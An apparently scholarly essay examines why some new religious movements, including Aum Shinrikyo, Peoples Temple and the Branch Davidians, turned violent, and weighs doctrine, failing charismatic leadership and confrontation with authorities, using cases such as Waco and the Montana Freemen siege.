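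Radicalisation Research's *Destroying the world to save It*, a review of Lifton's book, notes that his account is mainly psychological and barely covers how Aum's history shaped its actions. That history doesn't fit his theory perfectly. The Matsumoto gas attack targeted judges in a case involving Aum, and the Tokyo subway attack was most likely an attempt to disrupt a police raid. Lifton himself calls the subway attack improvised. The helicopter plan is evidence that Aum's leaders wanted to cause the apocalypse, but the attacks they carried out had much more ordinary aims.

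The Canadian Security Intelligence Service's *Doomsday Religious Movements* (2002) says that a group certain of winning the final battle may feel it has no choice but to trigger the rest of the catastrophe once it seems to have begun. Charles Manson's followers may be an example, since prosecutors said they killed to set off the race war he had prophesied.

Most of the other violent groups never tried to bring about the end of the world. Jones predicted a nuclear war for 15 July 1967 and moved his church to a part of California that a magazine had listed as safe. Jonestown was a later refuge, but by 1978 its leaders were exhausted and doubted that it could last. When they lost hope of surviving on earth, they chose death. The Solar Temple also despaired of a new age on earth and turned its hopes to the star Sirius. Watching only for groups that try to start Armageddon would have missed both.

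### Whether the doctrine came before the killing

If a doctrine prompted a killing, it must have existed first. The dates give a mixed answer.

| Group | Teaching | When it appeared | Deaths it might explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aum Shinrikyo | A ritual can improve a dead person's rebirth | About September 1988 | None by itself |
| Aum Shinrikyo | Killing can improve the victim's rebirth | Disputed: January 1987 to February 1989 | Murders from February 1989 |
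| Aum Shinrikyo | Mass destruction must purify the world | Spring 1990 | Gas attacks of 1994 and 1995 |
| Peoples Temple | Members may have to choose death over defeat | 1973 | November 1978 |
| Branch Davidians | Fire will purify the faithful | 1978 | Fire of April 1993, whose cause is disputed |

Aum's doctrine of poa seems at first to have been an excuse for killing. The group's first murder victim had helped cover up a member's accidental death and was about to expose it, which gave the group enough motive without the doctrine. Fair Observer says Aum's leaders used poa to interpret and justify both deaths. The World Religions and Spirituality Project also thinks the threat of exposure turned poa from a ritual for the dead into a reason to kill.

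But some of the doctrine was older. Bitter Winter, a magazine on religion, quotes Asahara as teaching in 1988 that the guru held an absolute position. Prosecutors at his trial dated the lethal teaching to January 1987, two years before the murder, and scholars have argued about the date ever since. A former senior member later gave researchers a large collection of cassettes from 1985 to 1994, which may let them settle the date from Asahara's own words.

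Poa may have begun as an excuse, but it did not remain one. When Asahara ordered the murder of a hostile lawyer in November 1989, the justification was already available, and it helped a doctor to welcome the task. Aum also had a practical motive, because the lawyer was investigating the group. It had much less practical reason to attack the public in the spring of 1990, when members released what they hoped was botulinum toxin in Tokyo to punish voters for rejecting them, since those voters were not about to expose anything. Asahara's humiliation might also explain the attack, but it is hard to see why his followers would have gone along with it unless they already thought of the public as condemned.

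The Peoples Temple had a doctrine of suicide five years before the deaths, but Wessinger reports that Jones first raised the idea in response to the defection of eight young members, so the teaching followed a conflict. Among the Branch Davidians the gap was longer. In 1978 Lois Roden, the group's prophet before Koresh, predicted in a taped Bible study that the faithful would undergo a baptism by fire. If Wessinger is right that this belief influenced members' actions in 1993, it had caused no harm in the fifteen years before federal agents attacked the building.

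Battal concludes that motives such as survival, power and privilege often matter more than theology, and that doctrine mainly serves to legitimize violence and ease the conscience. In *Religion and Violence*, the sociologist John Hall (2001) considers the similar view that religion amplifies violence whose main causes lie elsewhere. He thinks this view fits the conflict in Northern Ireland but is less useful for explaining recent revolutions and terrorist campaigns inspired by religion. Battal's account fits most of the evidence on the groups discussed here, but doctrine still matters because a leader who wants someone dead needs people willing to kill, and they are easier to find when doctrine eases their conscience.

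### Violent scriptures and peaceful believers

Asahara and Koresh both drew on the Book of Revelation, which hundreds of millions of Christians also regard as scripture. Tibetan Buddhists practise phowa without killing anyone. Members of the Church Universal and Triumphant, an American group, chanted to avert the catastrophe they expected, and a Catholic group called the Baysiders prayed the rosary for the same purpose. Other movements practise what Jacqueline Stone, a scholar of Japanese religions, calls "managed millennialism", in which believers expect salvation soon enough for their efforts to matter, but not so soon that it disrupts jobs and families.

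These examples show that violent scripture alone doesn't make people violent. They are weaker evidence about more specific teachings, because most of these believers leave the destruction to God. For Wessinger, a key question is whether believers expect God to overthrow the present order or think they must do it themselves. A fair comparison would need peaceful groups that taught their own members to kill, or taught that killing helps the victim. The Montana Freemen come close, since they expected to take part in a violent revolution but surrendered to the FBI in 1996 after an 81-day standoff. Taylor and Struve scored groups on apocalyptic teaching in general, so their figures cannot show how rare these more dangerous beliefs are.

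### Separating doctrine from leadership and conflict

The best evidence that doctrine itself matters would be a group whose beliefs changed while its leader and enemies stayed the same. Something like this happened near Waco. The Branch Davidians thought they were living through the Fifth Seal, a passage in Revelation that they took to mean some of them would die and the rest would follow after a short wait. Two Bible scholars, Phillip Arnold and James Tabor, argued in a radio broadcast that the wait would be much longer and that the group's leader, David Koresh, should come out and spread his message. On 14 April 1993, Koresh wrote that he would surrender once he had finished a book on the seals. The FBI attacked five days later. A survivor carried out a disk containing the first part of the book, which suggests that the promise was sincere, but nobody can know whether Koresh would have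 kept it.

Aum's successor groups gave up poa and have renounced violence. This is weak evidence that the doctrine contributed to the violence, because either Asahara's imprisonment or close police surveillance could also explain the change.

Deaths that a doctrine still led to after its leaders were gone would be better evidence of its influence. The Solar Temple's two leaders died in the first transit, in October 1994. Sixteen more people died in a second in December 1995, and five in a third in March 1997. A Heaven's Gate believer killed himself in February 1998, almost a year after the main group. Grief and loyalty to dead friends may have played a part, and some of those who died in 1995 were murdered. But no founder was alive to give the order, and the believers still used the form of death the doctrine had taught them.

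## Leaders who lose health, success or control

The Solar Temple's later deaths were unusual because they happened after its founders had died. In most of the violent groups, a living leader introduced the teaching that permitted killing or suicide. Dawson thinks these leaders did so because their authority had become insecure, and that their frustration then spread to the whole group.

*Crises of Charismatic Legitimacy and Violent Behavior in New Religious Movements* (2002) argues that the danger in charismatic leadership comes from mishandling certain problems, which every charismatic leader faces because this kind of authority needs constant proof. The paper does not treat charismatic leadership as dangerous in itself, since armies, businesses and political parties all look for people who have it.

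Walliss, in *Charisma, Volatility and Violence*, draws on Weber to explain why failure threatens a charismatic leader's authority. A prophet has to work miracles and a warlord has to win battles, or followers begin to suspect that the leader has lost the gift. Even the emperors of ancient China, who inherited their position, had to do public penance after a drought or a lost war, and sometimes had to abdicate. Unlike a bishop, the founder of a new religion has no office that preserves their authority when they disappoint people.

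### Dawson's four problems

The first problem Dawson describes is keeping up the leader's persona. Followers who see too much of a leader notice ordinary failings, while a leader who withdraws depends on aides, who may report only good news. Faking proof that the leader is special is riskier still, because anyone who knows it is fake can expose it. Asahara claimed that laboratories at Kyoto University had found unique DNA in his blood, which followers paid a million yen to drink. The lawyer Tsutsumi Sakamoto discovered that no such tests had taken place and threatened to make this public. According to Walliss, that is why Asahara had him killed.

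Followers also identify with the leader and project their own hopes onto him, which Dawson compares to falling in love. A careful leader limits this attachment, but a careless one demands ever greater sacrifices as proof of devotion and treats any departure as a betrayal. Robbins adds that narcissistic leaders may come to see followers as extensions of themselves, which makes it easier to sacrifice them.

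As a group grows, it comes to need accounts, schedules and officials, a change Weber called the routinization of charisma. Routine makes the group more stable, but it also gives other people power that does not depend on the leader's charisma. Leaders who resent this may keep changing the rules, invent emergencies or push out capable deputies, who are also the people best placed to refuse a violent order. Dawson notes that growth also distances the leader from members, and this distance can inflate the leader's reputation until the group has unrealistic confidence in what violence could achieve.

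The last problem is that leaders need new successes. The leaders of the Movement for the Restoration of the Ten Commandments of God predicted the end of the world for 1992, then 1995, then 31 December 1999. When the last date passed, members who had sold their property began asking for their money back. One of them filled a 96-page exercise book with complaints and pushed it under the door of the movement's prophet, Credonia Mwerinde. The leaders set a new date, 17 March 2000, and wrote down the names of members who complained. Witnesses told Ugandan investigators that these members went to a meeting with the leaders and never came back. Most of the remaining members died on the new date. Walliss thinks this and Heaven's Gate are the only two cases in which a crisis of the leader's authority may have been enough to cause the deaths without outside opposition.

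However, almost every founder of a new religion has all four problems. Dawson, like Galanter, drew his list from groups that became violent, and knowing that people died makes it easy to call a leader's response a mistake.

### Jim Jones

Jones had kept up his persona for years with faked healings, so his own visible decline was especially damaging. Residents of Jonestown heard him slur his words over the loudspeaker and saw him stagger and urinate in public. One member, quoted by Walliss, found him overweight and incoherent after not seeing him for several months. He told her he had cancer, heart trouble and a fungal lung infection, and that his temperature kept rising to 105°F. He was also taking amphetamines, sedatives and painkillers.

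Jones's followers helped him get the drugs. Some gave him their own prescriptions and promised to keep quiet, and members who worked as nurses smuggled supplies out of hospitals, according to A&E, which draws on the biographer Jeff Guinn. Jones forbade his followers to use recreational drugs, so the people who supplied him had to hide both the pills and the fact that his drug use contradicted his own rule.

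He also staged threats. In September 1977 he faked a sniper attack on himself and kept the settlement on alert for six days. He later held "white nights", emergencies in which he told residents that enemies were about to attack and sometimes had them rehearse mass suicide. False emergencies are an easy way for a leader to produce the new successes he needs, because he can take credit for surviving an attack that nobody made. But they also made residents live in fear of an invasion and grow used to the idea of dying together.

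Meanwhile Jones lost people who might have argued with him. Tim Stoen, his chief lawyer, left in 1977 and joined his opponents, and two trusted aides, Deborah Layton and Teri Buford, left in 1978. It isn't clear how much they would have restrained him, since all three had carried out his wishes for years. Members who criticised him inside the settlement risked punishment or sedation. The jonestown report's *Murder by Thorazine* finds that the settlement's medical supplies included a powerful antipsychotic drug, and cites survivors who saw several sedated people stumbling about, including young women whose only offence was rejecting Jones's sexual advances.

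### Shoko Asahara

Asahara largely caused his own failures by setting targets that no movement could have met. He said Aum needed a centre in every country and 30,000 enlightened renunciates (members who had given up ordinary life) by 1993 to prevent catastrophe. Between 1986 and 1988, the number of renunciates rose from 3 to 113 and lay membership from 35 to about 4,000. Most new religions would have celebrated such growth, but even in 1990 Aum had less than 2 percent of the renunciates it supposedly needed.

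Asahara's defeat in the February 1990 election was a more public failure. His followers campaigned outside subway stations in papier-mâché Asahara heads, singing a song that consisted mostly of his name. He had predicted that he would win the most votes, but he received 1,783 out of about 500,000. Walliss considers this the most damning of Aum's rebuffs. The defeat may help explain why Asahara later began targeting the public, but it cannot explain why the killing started, because Aum's first murders took place in 1989.

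From late 1993 Asahara claimed that enemies were spraying Aum's premises with poison gas, and he blamed the gas for his own poor health and that of his followers. This protected his image as a guru who sold healing, and it let followers see the group's weapons as a defence. Aum was making sarin by then, so leaks from its own plant may have caused some of the symptoms. It also fitted its buildings with large air filters, which suggests that somebody feared gas, but the filters would have protected members from Aum's own leaks as well as from an attack. In January 1995, after a newspaper reported traces of sarin near the group's main compound, Aum accused a local businessman of gassing it. Its leaders knew where the sarin came from, so that accusation was a lie, though some of the earlier claims may have been sincere.

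The psychiatric dispute over Asahara concerns his mental state after his arrest. During his trial, which began in 1996, he muttered incoherently and stopped communicating with his lawyers. Psychiatrists consulted by the defence thought he had become mentally ill in prison and could not take part in an appeal. A psychiatrist appointed by the Tokyo High Court concluded in 2006 that he was fit to do so, and the court agreed. Japan hanged him in July 2018. Even if the defence was right, a breakdown after ten years in prison, while facing execution, is weak evidence of his state of mind when he ordered the murders. Lifton described Asahara in those earlier years as grandiose and paranoid, but he relied largely on interviews with former members and did not examine Asahara.

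### Illness, paranoia and cause

Popular accounts tend not to separate the claims that the leader was ill, that he grew paranoid, and that illness or paranoia caused the violence. The Canadian Security Intelligence Service, for instance, attributes the Tokyo attack to apocalyptic beliefs combined with a leader "fixated on enemies". Asahara may have been fixated on enemies in 1995, but this could have accompanied his decision to kill without causing it.

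Jones's drug abuse is the best established of these facts. *You Don't Tell God He's Got a Drug Problem* points out that almost all of the more than 80 books about Jonestown mention it. Many of these books rely on the same few witnesses, but there is better evidence from the time itself. On a tape from 29 October 1978, Jones speaks very slowly and cannot hold a thought. The American autopsy found an amount of the sedative pentobarbital that would have been toxic to most people, which suggests he had built up a tolerance over a long period.

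It is less certain whether Jones also had a physical disease. Carlton Goodlett, his friend and physician, examined him three months before the deaths and feared he had a dangerous lung infection. Goodlett later said that without treatment Jones would have lived only a few more weeks, according to A&E. But several survivors, including Jones's lieutenant Tim Carter, told Time, for *Paranoia And Delusions*, that Jones's complaints were lies. The autopsy found no anatomical evidence of disease. However, the pathologists examined an embalmed body almost a month after death, so they could have missed an infection more easily than the advanced cancer Jones claimed to have.

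Asahara was overweight and hoarse by 1994, and there were rumours that he was dying of liver failure. He lived for another 23 years, so the rumours were almost certainly false. A leader who wrongly believes he is dying may act on that belief, as the leader of Heaven's Gate seems to have done, but there is little sign that Asahara thought he was dying.

Paranoia is harder to establish than illness, because both men had real opponents and both lied about them. Guinn thinks amphetamines contributed to Jones's belief that the CIA and FBI were tapping the church's phones, and amphetamines are known to cause paranoia. But Jones also staged a sniper attack, so he knew that at least one of his enemies was imaginary. It is also doubtful that his paranoia began in Guyana. Reiterman and Jacobs (1982), in *Raven*, trace the "seeds of madness" to his childhood in Indiana. For those early years they had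 to rely on memories collected after the deaths at Jonestown, when any cruelty in a boy would have seemed like a warning sign.

The claim that illness or paranoia caused the violence has the weakest support. Jones first raised the idea of collective suicide in 1973, well before his worst decline, though drugs and fear may have made him readier to act on it. In a recording made two weeks before the deaths, he scolds two children for pulling a creature's wings off, which is hard to reconcile with the view that he was completely deranged. Asahara's first murders don't require a psychiatric explanation. The victims threatened to expose him, and he did not begin claiming that Aum was being gassed until more than four years later.

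Much of the testimony about both men also comes from people who had a reason to stress the leader's madness or control. Former aides had to explain why they had served Jones, and Aum members facing the death penalty could hope for mercy if the court believed they had only been obeying their guru.

### The inner circle

This focus on the leader may be misplaced. Dawson warns that a leader's greed, lust or instability cannot explain why so many people entrust their fates to him. Mary McCormick Maaga, a scholar of religion, argues in *Hearing the Voices of Jonestown* (1998) that by 1978 an inner circle of mostly women was running the settlement and shared in the decision to die. Her argument is more plausible the more incapacitated Jones was, since someone else would have had to order supplies and manage the work of about a thousand people. At Rajneeshpuram, Rajneesh's secretary, Ma Anand Sheela,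 organised the poisonings, and it is still disputed whether he knew about them.

Dawson argues that in established groups violence happens only if the leader instigates and guides it. Reiterman and Jacobs take the same view of Jonestown. They accept that trusted aides knew at least part of the truth about Jones and rationalised whatever he did, but stress that he prepared the final act and ordered that the children be killed first. In 2004 the Tokyo court rejected the argument by Asahara's lawyers that his disciples had acted without him.

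Dawson is probably right about Jonestown and Aum, where it is hard to imagine the killings happening against the leader's wishes, but his claim is too strong as a general rule. The Solar Temple's second and third transits took place without either founder, and Rajneeshpuram is at best a doubtful case. The inner circle also helps explain how a failing leader can be dangerous, since a man who can barely stand poses little threat unless competent people hide his condition and carry out his orders.

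### Leaders who declined peacefully

Many leaders have lost their health or reputation without their groups killing anyone. L. Ron Hubbard spent his last years in hiding and poor health, and Scientology passed to new management when he died in 1986. Elizabeth Clare Prophet, who led the Church Universal and Triumphant, developed Alzheimer's disease and retired in 1999. By then she had handed daily management to a president. Dawson thinks insecure leaders resist this kind of routine administration.

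A leader's exposure as an abuser does not always lead to violence either. In *Sexual Abuse and the Charismatic Crisis*, Brodie (2010) studied the Kabalarian Philosophy, whose leader, Ivon Shearing, had sexually abused female members for decades. As several members became disillusioned together, his authority eroded and the abuse came to light. He was indicted on twenty criminal counts in 1997. The case was peaceful only in that nobody was killed, but Shearing had as much to fear from exposure as Asahara did.

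Hon-Ming Chen, the leader of Chen Tao, announced that God would appear on television in March 1998, and reporters were waiting when nothing happened. Chen told them they could regard what he had preached as nonsense, and offered to let people stone or crucify him. No one did, and many of his followers went home to Taiwan. Dawson thinks radicalisation can stop when people have a workable alternative, so having homes to return to may have mattered as much as Chen's humility. Most residents of Jonestown, by contrast, had given up their homes and savings to get there.

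## Confrontation with the authorities

At Waco, David Koresh faced armoured vehicles and a likely trial over the deaths of four federal agents, so he could not end his crisis with an apology, as Chen had. In his model of how conflicts turn violent, Bromley gives as much weight to what officials and other opponents do as to what a group believes.

### Bromley's stages

Bromley and Melton call the first stage of a conflict latent tension. The group and the surrounding society live by contradictory principles but may have no direct dealings. In nascent conflict, disputes arise, perhaps with a school inspector or an angry family. Each side regards the other as troublesome, but neither has organised for a fight. In intensified conflict, both sides recruit allies, harden their positions and come to regard each other as dangerous.

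Most conflicts never get that far, because at every stage either side can give ground or withdraw. During latent tension, the two sides need only leave each other alone. Once disputes have begun, a group can drop the practice that caused the trouble, or officials can accept partial compliance. Backing down is harder in intensified conflict, when each side has allies who will object, but it still happens. The Church Universal and Triumphant and the federal authorities, for example, negotiated an end to a growing confrontation. A group can also emigrate, as the Mormons did when they moved to Utah. Hall describes the Peoples Temple's move to Guyana as the same kind of migration, though in that case the conflict continued after the group moved.

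*Dramatic Denouements* (Bromley, 2002) defines a dramatic denouement as a stage that begins when one or both sides decide that the other is destroying the conditions they need to exist, and that they cannot tolerate this. A side that decides this then tries to settle the matter for good, either through "battle" or through "exodus", a collective withdrawal that can take the form of mass suicide. The only way out at this stage is for people to abandon a decision they already consider a last resort.

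Polarisation drives a conflict towards this point. Threats and public insults give each side evidence that the other is dangerous, which weakens anyone arguing for compromise. Secrecy leaves each side guessing about the other's plans, and people guessing about an armed opponent tend to assume the worst. When the two sides lose third parties they both trust, such as relatives, lawyers or scholars, they lose the people who could correct those guesses or suggest terms that neither side wants to offer first.

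In a paper published by CESNUR, a research centre on new religions, Eileen Barker argues that organisations that monitor cults can also raise or lower the chance of violence, mostly by influencing the press, police and government. Barker thinks the danger is greatest when each side defines the other as subversive, since a group that outsiders treat as deviant may withdraw and become more deviant.

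The stages are easier to recognise afterwards than at the time. Bromley gives officials no way to measure which stage a conflict has reached. Cimino (2002) reports in *Violence and new religions* that Bromley told a 2002 conference that objective measures predict violence poorly because so much depends on whether a group sees itself as under assault.

### The Branch Davidians at Waco

The Branch Davidians lived in relative obscurity for more than fifty years before Koresh took over. In 1989 he taught that he had to father children with women in the community, including other men's wives, and some of those he chose were legally minors. Several members left and, along with worried relatives and some of Koresh's former sexual partners, complained to reporters, the Texas child protection agency and federal agencies. Child protection workers investigated but could not document abuse. Bromley's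 model would lead us to expect an attempt at compromise at this stage, but the state could not agree to let a man have sex with children.

The conflict intensified when the federal Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms (ATF) began investigating whether the group was illegally making machine guns. The bureau sent in an undercover agent, whom the Davidians soon identified. *New Religious Movements and Violence*, Bromley's encyclopedia entry, says that the bureau also wanted a high-profile operation to help it resist budget cuts, and that Koresh's opponents gave it false information about drug manufacturing.

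On 28 February 1993 dozens of ATF agents tried to storm the building. The Davidians knew they were coming, because a television cameraman looking for the place had unintentionally warned a member. Four agents and six Davidians died in the day's shooting, and about 20 more agents were wounded. Who fired first is still in dispute. The raid looked to the Davidians like the start of the apocalypse, which they had expected to begin with an attack on them, while the government now saw them as people who had killed federal officers.

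The FBI took over and besieged the building for 51 days. Its negotiators had some success, and 35 people came out, 21 of them children. But its tactical teams were applying pressure at the same time, which conflicted with the negotiations. According to the Justice Department's own review, *Report on the Events at Waco, Texas* (Scruggs, Gonzalez and colleagues, 1993), two adults left on 12 March, and the FBI cut off the electricity that night. Seven more people left on 21 March, and that night the FBI played loud music at the building. These responses left anyone inside who had argued for cooperation with little to show for it. Koresh's side complained that the noise was stopping people from coming out, and only one more person left before the final assault.

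The Davidians had some contact with third parties. The FBI let two defence lawyers enter the building several times, and the Bible scholars Arnold and Tabor reached Koresh by radio. These contacts led Koresh to promise that he would surrender after finishing his book on the seals. He had broken earlier promises to the FBI, including one to come out on 2 March, and the FBI did not wait to see whether he would keep this one.

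On the morning of 19 April the FBI began using armoured vehicles to put tear gas into the building. A fire broke out about six hours later. According to the encyclopedia entry, 74 people died, 23 of them children.

### What the official inquiries found

Official inquiries blamed Koresh for the deaths but also found serious mistakes by the government. The Treasury Department, which then ran the ATF, concluded in 1993 that the raid's commanders had gone ahead even though they knew they had lost surprise. According to a later report by the U.S. House of Representatives, its joint inquiry of 1996 held Koresh ultimately responsible but called the ATF's investigation grossly incompetent. The inquiry also condemned the Attorney General's decision to approve the tear-gas plan.

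In a *Time* poll from August 1999, 61 percent of the public believed that federal officials had started the fire. John Danforth, a former senator, was then about to begin an inquiry as special counsel. Danforth (2000), who cites the poll in *Final Report to the Deputy Attorney General Concerning the 1993 Confrontation*, concluded that agents had not started or spread the fire and had not shot at the Davidians on 19 April. His interim findings, which CBS News quoted, were that Davidians burned down the building and shot at least 20 of their own people, including five children.

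Danforth did find that lower-level FBI employees had covered up a smaller matter. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Report Clears Feds in Deaths of Davidians*, they misled the public and Congress about three tear-gas canisters capable of starting a fire, though he concluded that the canisters did not cause the fire that killed the Davidians.

These findings rule out the theory that the government murdered the Davidians. They are less relevant to Bromley's argument, because an agency can obey the law and still choose tactics that make deaths more likely. Danforth (2000) explains in *Interim Report to the Deputy Attorney General Concerning the 1993 Confrontation* that he was looking for bad acts, not bad judgement.

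### Fear of another Jonestown

John Hall, who has studied both the Peoples Temple and the Branch Davidians, argues that memories of Jonestown helped bring about the raid. Former members and relatives warned officials that Koresh's followers might commit mass suicide. Bromley and Melton summarise Hall's view that these warnings shaped both how the ATF saw the group and its decision to use a "dynamic entry", a sudden armed assault. The planners reasoned that a quick raid, unlike a siege, would not give Koresh time to organise a suicide. The raid failed and led to the siege they had wanted to avoid.

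Some Davidians did shoot others and burn down the building, so the warning does not look foolish now. Hall could reply that they did so during an assault, after seven weeks under siege, so the warning may have been self-fulfilling. Nobody can know what the group would have done if the ATF had stayed away.

Hall's argument better explains why the ATF preferred a raid to a siege than why it considered either necessary. The House inquiry concluded that agents could have arrested Koresh away from the building. Fear of mass suicide was a good reason to try this first, so poor planning and the wish for a high-profile success probably also contributed to the decision to raid.

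### The Montana Freemen

Three years later the FBI handled another armed millennial group, the Freemen, very differently. The Freemen denied the federal government's lawful authority over them and occupied a farm near Jordan, Montana. They had issued worthless financial documents and threatened officials. On 25 March 1996 agents lured two leaders, LeRoy Schweitzer and Daniel Petersen, away from the others and arrested them without bloodshed.

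The FBI then surrounded the farm from a distance and avoided the displays of force it had used at Waco. It let relatives visit and brought in several outsiders whom the Freemen might trust, including Colorado state senator Charles Duke and Bo Gritz, a former soldier popular in the militia movement. Several scholars of religion, including Wessinger, advised the bureau. Duke and Gritz failed to get an agreement and left in frustration, but the FBI kept talking. It did not cut off the electricity until June. Near the end, it flew one of the Freemen to see Schweitzer in jail so that their leader could approve the terms. The last 16 people surrendered on 13 June.

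Judged by doctrine alone, the Freemen looked more dangerous than the Branch Davidians, because they hoped for revolution while the Branch Davidians mostly waited for God to act. The Freemen siege in Montana, which lasted 30 days longer than the Branch Davidian siege, shows that a long standoff can end without deaths.

But the Montana and Waco sieges differed in circumstances as well as tactics. Nobody had died in Montana when the siege began, so the Freemen faced prison for fraud and threats, and the agents outside had not lost colleagues. The FBI also had the main Freemen leaders in custody, while Koresh was inside with his followers and was their only authority on what God wanted. The comparison supports patience, but it cannot show that the Montana tactics would have worked at Waco. The 1985 federal siege of the Covenant, the Sword, and the Arm of the Lord also ended in surrender, so there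 is at least a second example of restraint working with an armed group.

### Intermediaries

Stuart Wright, a sociologist who studies government action against new religions, observes that these groups often come into conflict with the state but that violence is rare. He sees an inherent tension between charismatic and legal authority, because a prophet and a court may each demand to be obeyed first. This tension should produce more violence than it does, so he looks for something that limits the violence.

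His answer is intermediate groups, meaning organisations and people who stand between a movement and the state. They can stop officials from acting aggressively. They can also persuade a movement that the law will give it a fair hearing, so that it has something to lose by fighting. The second point fits what happened in 2008, when Texas authorities raided a polygamist Mormon community near Eldorado and removed more than 400 children. This might have seemed to the parents like an attack on everything they lived for. They went to court, and the Texas Supreme Court upheld a ruling that the state had to return the children.

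Wright, who has also collected data on raids, told the journalist Pellot that there had been more than 80 raids on more than 30 religious communities over 70 years. In *Countermovement Mobilization and State Raids on Minority Religious Communities*, Wright and Palmer (2018) found that raids in 19 democracies rose sharply from the 1990s, and linked the rise to organised opponents of these groups. Only a few raids on new religions have ended in mass deaths. Besides Waco, the best-known example is the 1985 police attack on MOVE in Philadelphia, which killed eleven people.

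These figures show that even raids seldom lead to mass violence, but not that intermediaries are the reason. Most of the groups may never have intended to fight, whether or not they had a lawyer or a sympathetic scholar to talk to. A proper test would compare similar confrontations with and without intermediaries. Waco had intermediaries too, and their efforts failed partly because the FBI stopped waiting. In Montana several intermediaries failed, and the FBI's willingness to keep trying may have mattered more than any of them.

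### Whether confrontation causes violence

Confrontation does not always lead to violence, since the Freemen and most of the communities in Wright's count did not kill anyone. Groups can also turn violent without it. Heaven's Gate largely avoided conflict with the authorities, and Aum Shinrikyo committed murders years before the police moved against it. Taylor and Struve found no significant difference in state repression between violent and peaceful groups, although their repression scores were doubtful.

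Confrontation could still make violence more likely in some groups. Any such effect is hard to measure because police tend to act against groups they already have reason to fear. Raided groups might therefore be more violent than others even if raids had no effect.

There is good evidence that confrontation contributed to the deaths at Waco. The gunfight of 28 February could not have happened if the ATF had not come to the building that day. The raid also turned a weapons investigation into a siege, and in March people left more slowly and then stopped leaving as the FBI increased the pressure. The Branch Davidians might still have become violent at some point without the confrontation.

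Hall says his model, in which violence depends on opponents winning over reporters and officials, fits Jonestown and Waco best. He accepts that internal problems, such as an ageing or ill leader, may also lead a group toward martyrdom. He treats the model as a guide for comparing cases, not as a law.

### Actual and perceived pressure

Connah's *Violence and New Religious Movements*, which compares the Peoples Temple and Aum, attributes the gap between actual and perceived pressure partly to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with what they see. When a prophet's promises fail, followers can reduce this discomfort by blaming a hostile world. They then see ordinary criticism as persecution and withdraw further, which leaves them fewer chances to find out that they are wrong.

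It helps to distinguish what outsiders did, what members believed, and what the leader told them, because a leader may know that a threat is false.

| Group | What outsiders did | What members believed or leaders claimed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch Davidians | An armed raid and a siege | The apocalypse had begun | Deaths during the final assault |
| Montana Freemen | Two arrests and a siege from a distance | The government had no lawful authority over them | Surrender |
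| Peoples Temple | Critical press reports, a campaign by relatives, Congressman Ryan's visit | The CIA would invade and torture the children | Murders and mass poisoning |
| Aum Shinrikyo | Hostile press reports, complaints by families, a lawyer's inquiries, later a police investigation | Enemies were trying to destroy Aum and were gassing its premises | Murders and gas attacks |

The government did surround the Branch Davidians. At Jonestown, the outside pressure was real but far smaller than Jones claimed. No army was coming, and Jones had faked at least one attack himself. His followers could not easily check his claims because he controlled most of their news.

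In Aum's case, violence came before much of the pressure. Connah notes that the 1989 murder of the lawyer Sakamoto and his family led to more questions from the police, the press and relatives. Asahara could then present these questions as persecution. Wessinger, whom Connah quotes, thinks the outside pressure on Aum was "hardly extreme". The main police raids began two days after the subway attack, not three days before it as Connah says, but Aum's leaders already expected them. The expected raids could still have been a motive for the attack, but they cannot explain the murders of 1989.

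Perceived pressure is a useful idea, but it can be applied too easily, because almost any group that kills will afterwards seem to have felt threatened. Connah acknowledges that it is hard to separate real from imagined pressures when many of the people who felt them are dead. Evidence from before the violence, such as recordings of what members said in private, would be better. Similar evidence from peaceful groups would show how many of them felt equally persecuted.

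The distinction also affects what officials can usefully do. They can reduce the force they use, but a frightened group may see a quiet perimeter as preparation for an attack. Someone the group trusts has a better chance of changing its mind. At Waco, Arnold and Tabor gave Koresh a different account of what the siege meant, although the armoured vehicles remained.

### Whether the theory excuses violent groups

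Critics object that this approach makes violent groups look like victims who only reacted to others. Robbins (1997) makes a friendly version of this criticism in *Religious Movements and Violence*. He credits scholars with showing how movements interpret their opponents' behaviour, but thinks some have overemphasized violence as a response to hasty officials. The Branch Davidians had stockpiled weapons, and Koresh had sexually abused girls, before any federal agents arrived.

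Bromley's encyclopedia entry on Waco lists "widespread child abuse" among the false claims that opponents passed to the ATF, yet it also says that Koresh had sexual relationships with teenage girls. The claim may have exaggerated the number of children abused or the nature of the abuse, but the complaint behind it was true. Calling former members part of an "oppositional coalition" makes it easy to overlook that some of them were reporting crimes.

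The usual reply is that explaining a death is different from assigning blame for it. Koresh can be fully responsible for abusing girls, and the people who set the fire can be fully responsible for setting it, even if the FBI's tactics made the fire more likely. Bromley's model also allows for a movement to start the final crisis, so it does not require treating the state as the aggressor.

This reply works for the siege, when officials had several lawful options and some were safer than others, but it works less well for the beginning of the conflict. In the model, accommodation and retreat are ways to avoid violence, but when a group is abusing children, retreat leaves them with their abusers. Officials should instead ask how to enforce the law without giving the group's leader the battle he has predicted. Texas had good reason to investigate Koresh for child abuse, and the ATF had good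 reason to investigate his guns, but neither investigation required dozens of armed agents to storm a building with children inside.

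## How the Peoples Temple came to the deaths at Jonestown

The crisis at Jonestown grew over five years out of members' departures, a custody case, lawsuits and press reports. Unlike the Branch Davidians, the people there never faced an armed raid. *Understanding Jonestown and Peoples Temple* (Moore, 2009) gives a carefully dated account of those years. Two of Moore's sisters, Carolyn Layton and Annie Moore, belonged to Jones's inner circle and died at Jonestown. That might lead Moore to judge them gently, but the book quotes letters in which both discuss killing the settlement's children.

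### From California to Guyana

Jones founded the Temple in Indianapolis in the 1950s as a racially mixed church, and in 1965 he took about 140 followers to northern California. The Temple opened churches in San Francisco and Los Angeles in 1972, and in time most of its members were Black, many of them old or poor. According to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Peoples Temple Timeline*, the Temple ran care homes, offered free medical tests and helped people claim benefits the government owed them. Some members gave it their wages in return for a room, meals and a small allowance, and older ones handed over their Social Security payments for lifelong care. This support gave people good reasons to join, but anyone who left later had to start again with very little.

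In 1973, eight young members left the Temple after accusing its leaders of racism, and their departure led Jones to propose collective suicide for the first time. That autumn, after someone set fire to the San Francisco church, the Temple's board voted to build a settlement in Guyana, a socialist country in South America. Maaga's *Freedom and Loyalty, a Deadly Potion* (1998) points out that the eight had held no important posts, so the Temple could easily manage without them. But Jones and his aides had begun to talk about death as an answer to people leaving.

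Jones gave his inner circle wine at a meeting in San Francisco, probably in 1976, and then told them they had drunk poison. Moore reports that nobody rebelled and that some people worried that their children were not taking part. Jones then said it had been a test. His aides could still have walked out into a large American city, so isolation cannot explain why they did not rebel.

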